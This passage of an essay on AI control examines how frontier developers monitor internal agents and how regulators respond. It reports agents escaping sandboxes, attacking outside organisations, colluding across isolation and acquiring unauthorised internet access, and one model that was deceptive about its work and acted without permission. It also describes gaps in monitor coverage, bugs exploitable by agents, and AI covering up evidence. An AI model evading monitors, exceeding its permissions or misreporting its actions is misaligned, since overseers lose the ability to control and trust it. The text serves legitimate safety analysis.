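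Some of what safety staff asked for may not have been worth much in itself, and the people asking sometimes knew this. A developer that refused such a request could have done little harm to safety while showing its employees a good deal about how far to trust it.

Evidence from staff who have left can mislead in both directions. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, so those who stayed silent may still have had complaints. Others may cite safety when they left for another reason, since, as one commenter noted, quitting over safety sounds better than quitting over poor performance. Still, people who have left know more than outsiders about whether they could have achieved anything by staying, and their decision to go is some evidence that they couldn't.

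Greenblatt thought staying could be viable for someone willing to put up with a potentially pretty unpleasant workplace and concentrate on implementing safety measures, or on preparing to implement them later. Many safety researchers want a different job. Those who mainly want to publish research lose little by moving, but a person who knows the company's systems and can get a monitor running on them may be very hard to replace from outside.

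Staff who stay can also use the threat of leaving. By June 2026, Shlegeris had shifted some of his hopes from quiet insiders to this kind of pressure. In his post for Redwood Research, he treats direct negotiation by employees as its cleanest form. Because employees work at the company, they are well placed to choose what to ask for and to check whether the company keeps the agreement.

A threat to quit works only if the company wants the employee to stay. Ten safety researchers at a company that doesn't value their work have little leverage, and some managers might be pleased to see them leave. The engineers who build the company's most capable models have far more leverage. Shlegeris therefore suggests getting more of a company's valuable employees to push for safety, perhaps without anyone making an explicit threat.

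This has its own risk, because many of those employees won't have thought much about the subject and the company may be able to placate them with small concessions. The ten could try to direct their colleagues' concern towards measures that matter, but Shlegeris admits this might be clumsy in practice.

Employees tried acting together in July 2026 with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike resigning, a joint letter lets staff raise a concern while keeping their jobs and access. Its force still depends on whether managers think they might lose people they need, and managers could need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work. Staff might then have the least leverage when control is supposed to matter most, so they have a reason to bargain early for commitments that would be awkward to reverse.

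### What can outsiders do for them?

Shlegeris expects far more people worried about catastrophic risk to be outside the careless company than inside it. He wants the outsiders to produce exportable research, meaning safety work done in one organisation that another can use with little effort. Ten people who had to invent, test and build every measure themselves would make little progress. If other researchers had already done most of this work, the ten could spend their time implementing the measures at their own company.

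The best division of labour depends on which companies are ahead. If one irresponsible company has a clear lead, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritise research the leader can import over reducing the risk from their own AI systems. If several companies are level and only some are careless, staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there. They don't need to use its AI to produce research for everyone, because people at the other companies can do that.

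A company can follow the first piece of advice only if it knows it is behind. One commenter pointed out that this is hard to know, since developers keep important information about their capabilities private. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI company giving way to a leader it considered irresponsible. The company would probably be tempted to try to catch up instead, especially if it thought it would be the safer winner.

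Safety staff may also find it hard to share evidence of risk outside the company. A very irresponsible developer might stop them from publishing evidence that its models are dangerous, or from doing the research at all. Outsiders could do the research instead, but the developer might be sceptical of results from somebody else's models. The commenter who raised both problems didn't know how to reconcile them.

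A more ordinary obstacle is that someone has to fit safety measures into the company's systems. According to the summary of Shah's interview with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, Shah thinks implementing safety work within a frontier company's competing constraints is a bigger challenge than figuring out what work to do. A paper showing that a monitor works in a laboratory leaves most of that implementation to the ten safety staff. They would get more help from working code, an estimate of the computing power it needs, and a version of the monitor simple enough for them to maintain without asking other teams for favours.

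Outsiders can learn what would be useful by working inside a company for a while. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, described having employee-level access to Anthropic's models while remaining an outside researcher bound by confidentiality. He worked with members of its Alignment Stress-Testing team and thought the arrangement was potentially a very good model for safety research. But a company that barely tolerates its own safety staff may not let outsiders in as Anthropic did. Researchers who want to help the ten people at such a company may have to build tools for systems they have never seen, which is a good reason to keep those tools simple.

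## What have AI companies put into practice so far?

Most of what the public knows about control measures inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Some measures have only been promised. Companies say others are already in use, and outsiders have tested a few of those. Even outside tests go out of date, because they only show how a system worked during the weeks of testing.

| Company | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
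|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of internal coding agents | Running; outsiders tested the July version |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools | Running, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Safety cases for frontier training | Promised in September; introduced by November, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Monitoring of internal agents | Running; outsiders tested part of it early in the year |
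| Anthropic | Auto mode in Claude Code | Running; outsiders did a pilot test |
| Anthropic and Meta | Sabotage evaluations | Done, with results published |
| Google DeepMind | Control plan for internal agents | Plan published in June |

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

After an OpenAI coding agent works on a task inside the company, another AI model reviews the record of its actions and written reasoning and rates how worrying the record is. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of these records in its first five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

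That is about 46 moderate alerts a week, which a small team could read properly. (Anthropic's monitors flag far more than its staff could ever read, but the two companies probably mean different things by a flag.)

The monitor may have raised no top-level alerts because no agent was scheming, or because it missed the scheming. OpenAI cites as evidence for the monitor that it flagged everything employees had reported separately. One reader objected that this was a weak test, since employees mostly report behaviour that nobody tried to hide. An OpenAI researcher replied that a model would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor, and that this would probably show up in current models' reasoning. That reply is fair as long as developers can read the reasoning.

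OpenAI also said that the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of frontier models, and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research later had a chance to check. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks at the company, from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

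CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) explains that this estimate covers agents running through one of OpenAI's general programming interfaces. For Codex, the company's coding agent, 99.2% of internal traffic was eligible.

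OpenAI's "99.9%" claim was roughly right about the product the company had in mind, but anyone who thought it applied to OpenAI's agents in general would have been badly misled. A dangerous agent could be running elsewhere, where between 6% and 25% of the traffic may have had no monitoring.

Rein and Kaufman also found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Outsiders have therefore checked only the system OpenAI had in July, before the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators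 could not independently disclose what it had removed.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Rein had done a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, on part of its internal monitoring and security. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed one of them, a bug that left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours. Rein suspected that another 5 to 20 basic bugs remained that agents could find and use.

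He thought Anthropic's monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, "probably within a few days or weeks", but that the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower. This might be good enough if the first attacks are clumsy and a single discovery makes the company investigate everything else, but it is much less reassuring if one early attack can do lasting damage or weaken the safeguards that would catch the next one.

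The agents of early 2026 were poor attackers. Rein gave them 32 ideas for defeating Anthropic's safeguards, half good and half bad, and asked them to identify the good ones. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human researcher got about 90% on a sample of 12. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring came from "security by obscurity", since the agents usually didn't know how the system worked. That protection could disappear even with every safeguard still running, if later agents know more about the company's code or are better at guessing how the system works.

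METR used these results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that AI agents inside the participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR added that such a deployment at Anthropic would have been fragile, because staff could easily have shut it down. It also concluded that the agents there would probably have made a fatal mistake while trying to secure the deployment.

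Claude Code's auto mode can block an action before the agent takes it, unlike after-the-fact monitoring. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes an outside attempt to defeat it. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, called this a pilot meant mainly to develop a method for testing monitors. The pilot shows that Anthropic will let outsiders attack a safeguard in a product, though it falls far short of regular inspection.

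In a sabotage evaluation, an evaluator gives a model an ordinary task and a hidden second one, such as planting a fault, to see whether it can do both without the monitor noticing. *ControlConf 2026* reports that Anthropic and Meta have both included such tests in recent system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models. The tests don't protect anyone by themselves. A poor score should lead to tighter safeguards, but a company can report the score in a system card without committing to act on it.

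Outsiders also review Anthropic's reasoning. METR's *Updates* lists four reviews in 2026 of Anthropic's reports on sabotage, misalignment and automated research, the latest on 5 November. A reviewer can find a bad argument in a report, but needs the kind of access Rein had to find a monitor that isn't running.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is less evidence for the other large American developers. Google DeepMind's June control plan rightly focuses on internal agents, but it only states what the company intends to do. Google DeepMind and Meta also took part in METR's risk report, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. This gave METR some information about both companies, but the embedded test it drew on took place at Anthropic.

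The available comparison of xAI with other developers covers its policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI, unlike most developers, relies heavily on numerical benchmarks to assess its models. A benchmark can measure a tendency such as lying, but it can't show whether a monitor is running on the company's internal agents or who reads its alerts.

Broader ratings put the companies in a similar order. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", the category closest to the concerns of control researchers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also said that the top four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified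 danger thresholds. Companies were adding monitors during the same period.

### What SaferAI's percentages measure

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' stated plans for managing the risks of their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them at SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

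Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the industry would score 53%, according to SaferAI's ratings page as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. Stelling and colleagues' paper gives a figure of 54%, three times the median company's score.

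The composite score is the most useful of these numbers because it shows how much companies could improve by copying practices that other developers have already written down. Anthropic could gain nearly 20 points this way, and the median company could triple its score. This fits the view that companies lack willingness more than ideas. But even the composite misses nearly half of the available points, so companies can't reach a good standard just by learning from each other.

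Control is only a small part of what SaferAI measures. Monitoring an agent would count mainly towards treating risks, and the rest of the score depends on things like whether the company set a clear limit on acceptable risk. The ratings also depend on documents. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored fairly low despite doing some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. A company could therefore get little credit for an excellent monitor that it runs, or get credit for one that it has described but never turned on.

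### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated, and its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. They don't seem to have been pursuing a long-term plan against OpenAI, so the incident tested the company's safeguards against an easier opponent than a schemer.

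The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its technical report.

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring coding agents, with people ready to review serious cases. It also had a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, and says that it now monitors frontier models in most settings. This suggests that the main failure in July was incomplete monitoring. OpenAI seems to have relied on sandboxing where the agents were most dangerous, although monitoring might have helped there.

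Such gaps are easy to leave in research environments. Staff there deliberately give models dangerous tasks, so alarming behaviour looks normal, and the agents don't yet have users who might complain. A company that thinks of safety as something to add before release will tend to protect these environments last.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The first of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

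Both companies were therefore running some of the most closely studied monitoring in the industry while their agents attacked real organisations during tests. A company's best-known safeguard may be poor evidence of how safe its systems are in places where nobody thought to add safeguards.

OpenAI searched its records for other unauthorised activity only after a serious breach prompted it to. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these incidents may have been minor, but the number suggests that many outsiders besides Hugging Face had an interest in how well OpenAI monitored its agents.

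METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence, and the company could redact their findings. One commenter argued that nobody in another industry would call such an investigation independent, since OpenAI could also refuse access next time. This dependence is a good reason to doubt any reassuring conclusions in these accounts, but a weaker reason to doubt the embarrassing ones, which OpenAI had a strong incentive to remove.

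### How long does a company take to act on an alarm?

A control measure such as a monitor can have perfect coverage and raise the right alarm, but it still fails if the harm is done before anyone decides what to do.

One writer on control has claimed, without citing a documented case, that weeks of discovery, escalation and legal review pass between someone flagging a model and the company withdrawing it. Companies and evaluators have mostly reported shorter intervals, but these cover different parts of the process.

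| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor flags a serious case | The case goes to a person for review | Within 30 minutes |
| Rein finds a gap in Anthropic's monitoring | Anthropic fixes it | Under 24 hours |
| OpenAI's agents finish attacking Hugging Face | OpenAI links the attack to them | 7 days |
| OpenAI staff order a research workload to stop | The models stop producing output | Within 35 seconds |

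The last figure, 35 seconds, is for Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced on its *Safety* news page on 9 November. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI built the shutdown control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so a research team doesn't have to write its own way of shutting an agent down. This removes one possible cause of delay, but the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, so they don't include any delay before that.

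Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes to reach a person, the managers take two days to decide, and stopping the agents takes another hour. Only the 30-minute figure comes from a real company. Cutting the last step to 35 seconds would shorten the whole process by 2%. Letting the person who reads the alert stop the agents immediately would shorten it by about 97%, though some of those stops would be false alarms. Companies have published the least about the managers' decision, the step that matters most in this example.

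OpenAI has acted quickly at least once. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on about the day of the incident. In July, OpenAI had taken a week to discover that its agents were involved. The September case was simpler, and OpenAI was under far more scrutiny by then, but the faster response is the kind of change one hopes to see after a warning shot.

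There is also some evidence that OpenAI will act on problems with a model even when doing so slows its own staff. In July the company disclosed that it had found problems with an unreleased model in internal use. An employee quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi said that OpenAI had taken down "a well loved system" for further testing, which slowed its work somewhat. Thezvi replied that OpenAI deserved credit, but that it was bad news for this to count as good news.

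Fast decisions also depend on reliable records, because a manager who must first check whether a log is genuine will take longer to shut anything down. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should protect the tools that record agents' activity as carefully as other critical security systems.

### What companies promised afterwards

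On 28 September, during its training pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI called for developers to have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate misalignment incidents.

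Requiring the argument before training continues is better than requiring it before release, because the July and September incidents both happened before release. But OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A company can work toward such a goal for years without ever stopping a training run because of it.

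The first opportunity to apply it came three days later, on 1 October, when OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already cut its research systems off from the internet and directed teams of its own agents to try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

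This is useful evidence, and OpenAI published more of it in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. A safety case would also have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The word "trivially" could still allow many harder routes, which matters more because OpenAI expects its next models to be better at finding them.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Researchers raised concerns and managers acted on them, but it is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by doing so. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions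 is also a bad product, and the company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before. A stronger test of whether managers will act on such concerns would be a model that was popular with customers and dangerous only inside the company.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, and monitored all internal deployments that used tools. In May, OpenAI had promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework* only to bring some internal deployments into its risk management process. If the November statement is accurate, OpenAI has closed the largest gap that Rein and Kaufman measured. They assessed the system as it stood in July and did not evaluate the changes then under way, so OpenAI's statement remains unverified.

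Anthropic has said that it will delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that no safety incident prompted the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The decision is significant because Anthropic's February policy promised delay only in narrow circumstances. Six weeks is short, but Anthropic is giving up training time without an incident forcing it to.

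OpenAI now wants every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, it proposes that the proof focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the rule. OpenAI would set the levels partly by how well a model predicts text, and it has published its own models' scores as a start. Its chief scientist admits that such scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's because they come from its internal code.

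## Can governments, auditors and public pressure get control measures used?

Someone would have to enforce OpenAI's proposal that developers prove their safeguards are adequate. Governments are the obvious candidates, and auditors, insurers and voters can also put pressure on a company. How much pressure they apply depends on political will, meaning the willingness of companies and governments to make sacrifices to reduce a risk.

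### How much could political will reduce the risk?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted possible futures by their level of political will. Greater political will leaves more time for safety work before AI systems become too powerful.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
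| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by spending its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | Very little, and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Plan D is the situation of the ten people at a careless company. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D, compared with 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgements of risks that nobody has measured or could measure.

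Greenblatt has since revised his estimates. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of how Plan A could go, to which he contributed. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that it will happen. By then Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A was about 19%, while Plan D stayed at 45%. Plan A's apparent advantage had therefore shrunk by almost a third within a year, from 38 percentage points to 26, because one person changed his mind. This suggests that the estimates are uncertain.

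Even the smaller difference is large enough that if advocates could make Plan A one percentage point more likely at the expense of Plan D, they would reduce the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a percentage point. But some of the difference may have little to do with political will. Governments that could agree on a ten-year delay would probably also have clearer evidence of the danger and be generally more competent than governments in a Plan D world. Advocates who won the agreement without those advantages might reduce the risk by less.

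Greenblatt himself concluded that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, where a company's staff and leaders matter most.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk, criticises Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed when people could be working to raise it. He acknowledges that his organisation does the kind of work he wants more of, and says readers can regard this either as a conflict of interest or as two years of data.

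A 2026 essay extends Shlegeris's point about unused safety measures from companies to governments. It estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people determine how much political will there is, and that most of them have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. By its count, 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. The essay also reports an exact-phrase search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, which found that fewer than 1% mentioned risks to human existence. A reader who looked more broadly found that about 7% raised loss of control in some form.

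This is decent evidence that few officials think about the risk, but weaker evidence that officials who did understand it would get safety measures adopted. One of his own examples points the other way. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is fairly cheap, experts have wanted it for years, and the American government's AI plan mentions it, but it still isn't mandatory. Officials understood the problem well enough to write down the solution, so something other than a lack of understanding stopped them.

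One of his opponents, the American policy analyst Dean Ball, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks governments in a hurry to act will lock in bad rules. For example, many current control monitors read a model's written reasoning, which may stop being possible. If a law required that kind of monitor, companies might have to keep paying for it after it became useless, leaving less money for its replacement.

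The head of CeSIA replies that the disagreement depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance of an AI takeover is close to 50%, he says, the danger of doing nothing is far greater than the danger of a bad rule. That is a good reply to someone who wants no rules, but it doesn't help much in choosing between rules, because a person who expects catastrophe has even more reason to avoid wasting the one law a legislature may be willing to pass.

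Richard Ngo has argued that raising awareness can backfire when advocates have no concrete proposals, since alarmed people may respond by starting new AI companies. OpenAI is the usual example. Advocacy can also turn safety into a partisan issue. The head of CeSIA partly accepts Ngo's point and thinks the solution is for advocates to bring specific requests, of which there are now plenty. He responds to the concern about partisanship by saying that AI policy is already partisan.

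### What does a company do when outsiders press it?

A company under pressure tries to satisfy whoever is applying it. In his post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris says this breaks the tradeoff model.

Of the three invented measures from earlier, A and B together cut the risk by 9 percentage points and usefulness by 3%, while C alone cuts the risk by 6 points and usefulness by 4%. Suppose the regulator has only heard of C, so the company adopts C instead of A and B. The company then loses a third more usefulness for a third less risk reduction, but anyone who judged it by how much usefulness it gave up would think it had become more careful.

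More pressure doesn't solve this. If the company became willing to give up 7%, it could use all three measures, but a regulator who doesn't recognise A and B would give it no credit for adding them. The company would probably stop at C and keep the other 3%.

Suppose the company could also choose a measure D, which gives up 0.5% of usefulness and cuts no risk, but looks much like C from outside. A company that only wants to satisfy the regulator will choose D. This is safety theatre, the use of measures that satisfy an audience without much reducing the risk. It can happen without anyone lying. The directors of the haulage company might install a wall of screens showing every driver's fatigue level, show it proudly to visitors, and never notice that nobody watches it at night.

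Audiences other than poorly informed employees can also distort the choice of safety measures. Professional risk assessors need arguments that seem reasonable to some important audience, so they concentrate on the dangers they can justify to it. Legislators must choose safety measures years in advance, partly based on what outsiders can verify, and industry lobbyists then try to change the bill.

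A law could avoid much of this by limiting the risk itself. If it capped the chance of AI takeover that a company could impose each year, the company would have a reason to find A and B on its own. Shlegeris doubts that any government will do this sensibly. He expects the real risk to be so high that a regulator would find it insane, and a government that believed it would do something far more drastic than set a limit. If a company certifies that it is under an official threshold, he will almost surely think the assessment is wrong.

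### Why does it help if outsiders can test a measure?

Shlegeris has long liked control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more robustly than alignment, even at a company that doesn't sincerely want control to work. An outsider can test a monitor by planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches, without determining any model's goals, and Measure D would fail that test.

The test has to cover more than the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted attacks but covers only 75% of the company's agents. It would catch about 68% of attacks spread evenly across the agents, and none by an agent that deliberately attacked only where it was unmonitored. An outsider who could test only the monitor would report a catch rate close to 90%. Rein and Kaufman found similar gaps in coverage at OpenAI because they could read its code and interview its staff.

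A company can also tune a monitor to the attacks it expects from evaluators. Evaluators can make that harder by keeping their attacks secret and returning at short notice. They could also plant a serious alert and time how long managers take to act on it. Evaluators need access to do any of this, and so far companies have decided who gets it.

Insurers could make that access a condition of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when buying insurance makes companies safer, given that an insured company has less reason to be careful. Insurers can charge more for risky behaviour, inspect their customers, refuse to cover those who ignore a safety code, and pay for safety research. These efforts reduce harm overall only if they outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Some insurers have spread good practice through an industry, while others have underpriced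 risks to win customers, or have encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could help a lot with frontier AI, but that the market won't achieve this by itself. He wants governments to require cover only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that the major developers own jointly. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster at any of them has a reason to check whether their monitors work. Like liability, though, insurance would do little about a catastrophe so large that nobody was left to claim.

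### What do the laws require?

Laws on frontier AI grew out of product laws, which are designed for things that start to endanger people at about the time they are sold. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why this approach suits internal deployment badly. A regulator can learn about a public model from users, journalists and rivals who test it, but it gets no such information about a model that stays inside the company. It also can't demand information about a system it doesn't know exists. Internal systems change continuously, so an assessment can go out of date without a release to prompt a new one. By comparison, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see the monitoring data in real time.

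The EU AI Act has applied to the makers of large general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European AI Office could enforce those rules from August 2026. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment at all. Kwon and Casper think the wording suggests that it does, because the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use". The main exemption is for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a developer whose agents mainly do AI research might well try to claim it.

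A code of practice, summarised in METR's (2026) guide to frontier AI law, spells out how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, while Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model. Their security measures must also protect against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. That comes closer to requiring control than anything in the American state laws, though companies can choose their own methods. Signatories should also bring in outside evaluators for each new frontier model and at least every six months for their most capable ones, unless a new model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. But signatories only have to report on a model in detail before putting it on the European market, so for a model that never leaves the company, the AI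 Office mostly has to rely on the company's general safety framework.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and every three months they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The law therefore clearly covers internal deployment, but it does so through confidential summaries that the companies write themselves. The state doesn't get the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.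 The group advocates stricter rules, but it is hard to see what else the state could rely on.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, the event control researchers worry about most. The other categories mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so if an agent broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

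New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is much like California's law, but it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Developers must also register, so the state will know which companies the law covers.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027 and a year later will start requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor annually. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company must provide whatever the audit reasonably needs and publish a redacted version of the report. As METR points out, the auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. This can still be valuable for control, but only if the company has committed to control measures in its framework. If it has committed to monitoring every internal agent, for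 example, the auditor should find out whether it did.

The first of these audits will take place in 2028. Several speakers at the 2026 control conference used a timeline on which AI systems might have automated coding by then.

Two other California bills concern certifiers and auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private bodies that could certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could make it easier to hire a competent auditor, but it wouldn't require anyone to run a monitor.

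President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies are to monitor their frontier models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They are also to have internal monitoring teams, pay for independent assessments, and set up board committees to make sure that the problems auditors find get fixed. These terms are close to what control researchers want. They cover training, where OpenAI's agents caused trouble in July and September, and they address who acts on an alarm. But the accord is voluntary, and by November the administration still hadn't said how it would check compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

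| Rule | Internal deployment | Control measures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covered, but disputed | Must guard against models copying themselves out; company chooses how | European AI Office and outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | Covered by quarterly summaries | None named; company must follow its own framework | State officials, with no independent verification |
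| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | State officials, with a register of developers |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Independent auditors, on procedure only |
| White House Accord | Covered, as reported | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | Assessors hired by the companies; no stated government check |

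The most demanding agreement is therefore the one nobody can enforce. Similarly, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law.

Even a modest law can make it harder for a company to drop a promise. Under SB 53, a company that commits to a monitor in its framework and then quietly turns it off has broken the law and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The state laws may therefore do more to keep control measures in use than to get them adopted. The effect is probably small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the law's stricter tier, and a company can revise its framework. The law also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

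### How stable are the government institutes?

Someone in government has to understand control well enough to tell a working monitor from one that is just for show. In the United States, that job would naturally belong to a small Commerce Department centre that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation for far too long. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre's main role stayed more or less the same. It would still test models and be the industry's main contact in government. But its new tasks, listed in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, focused on "demonstrable risks" such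 as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and scheming is almost by definition hard to demonstrate. The centre was also to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, which could include the European rules.

The events of 2026 damaged the centre more than its new name did. In April, Collin Burns lost the director's job within days of getting it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the White House also left the centre out of a new programme for coordinating reports of security flaws found with AI.

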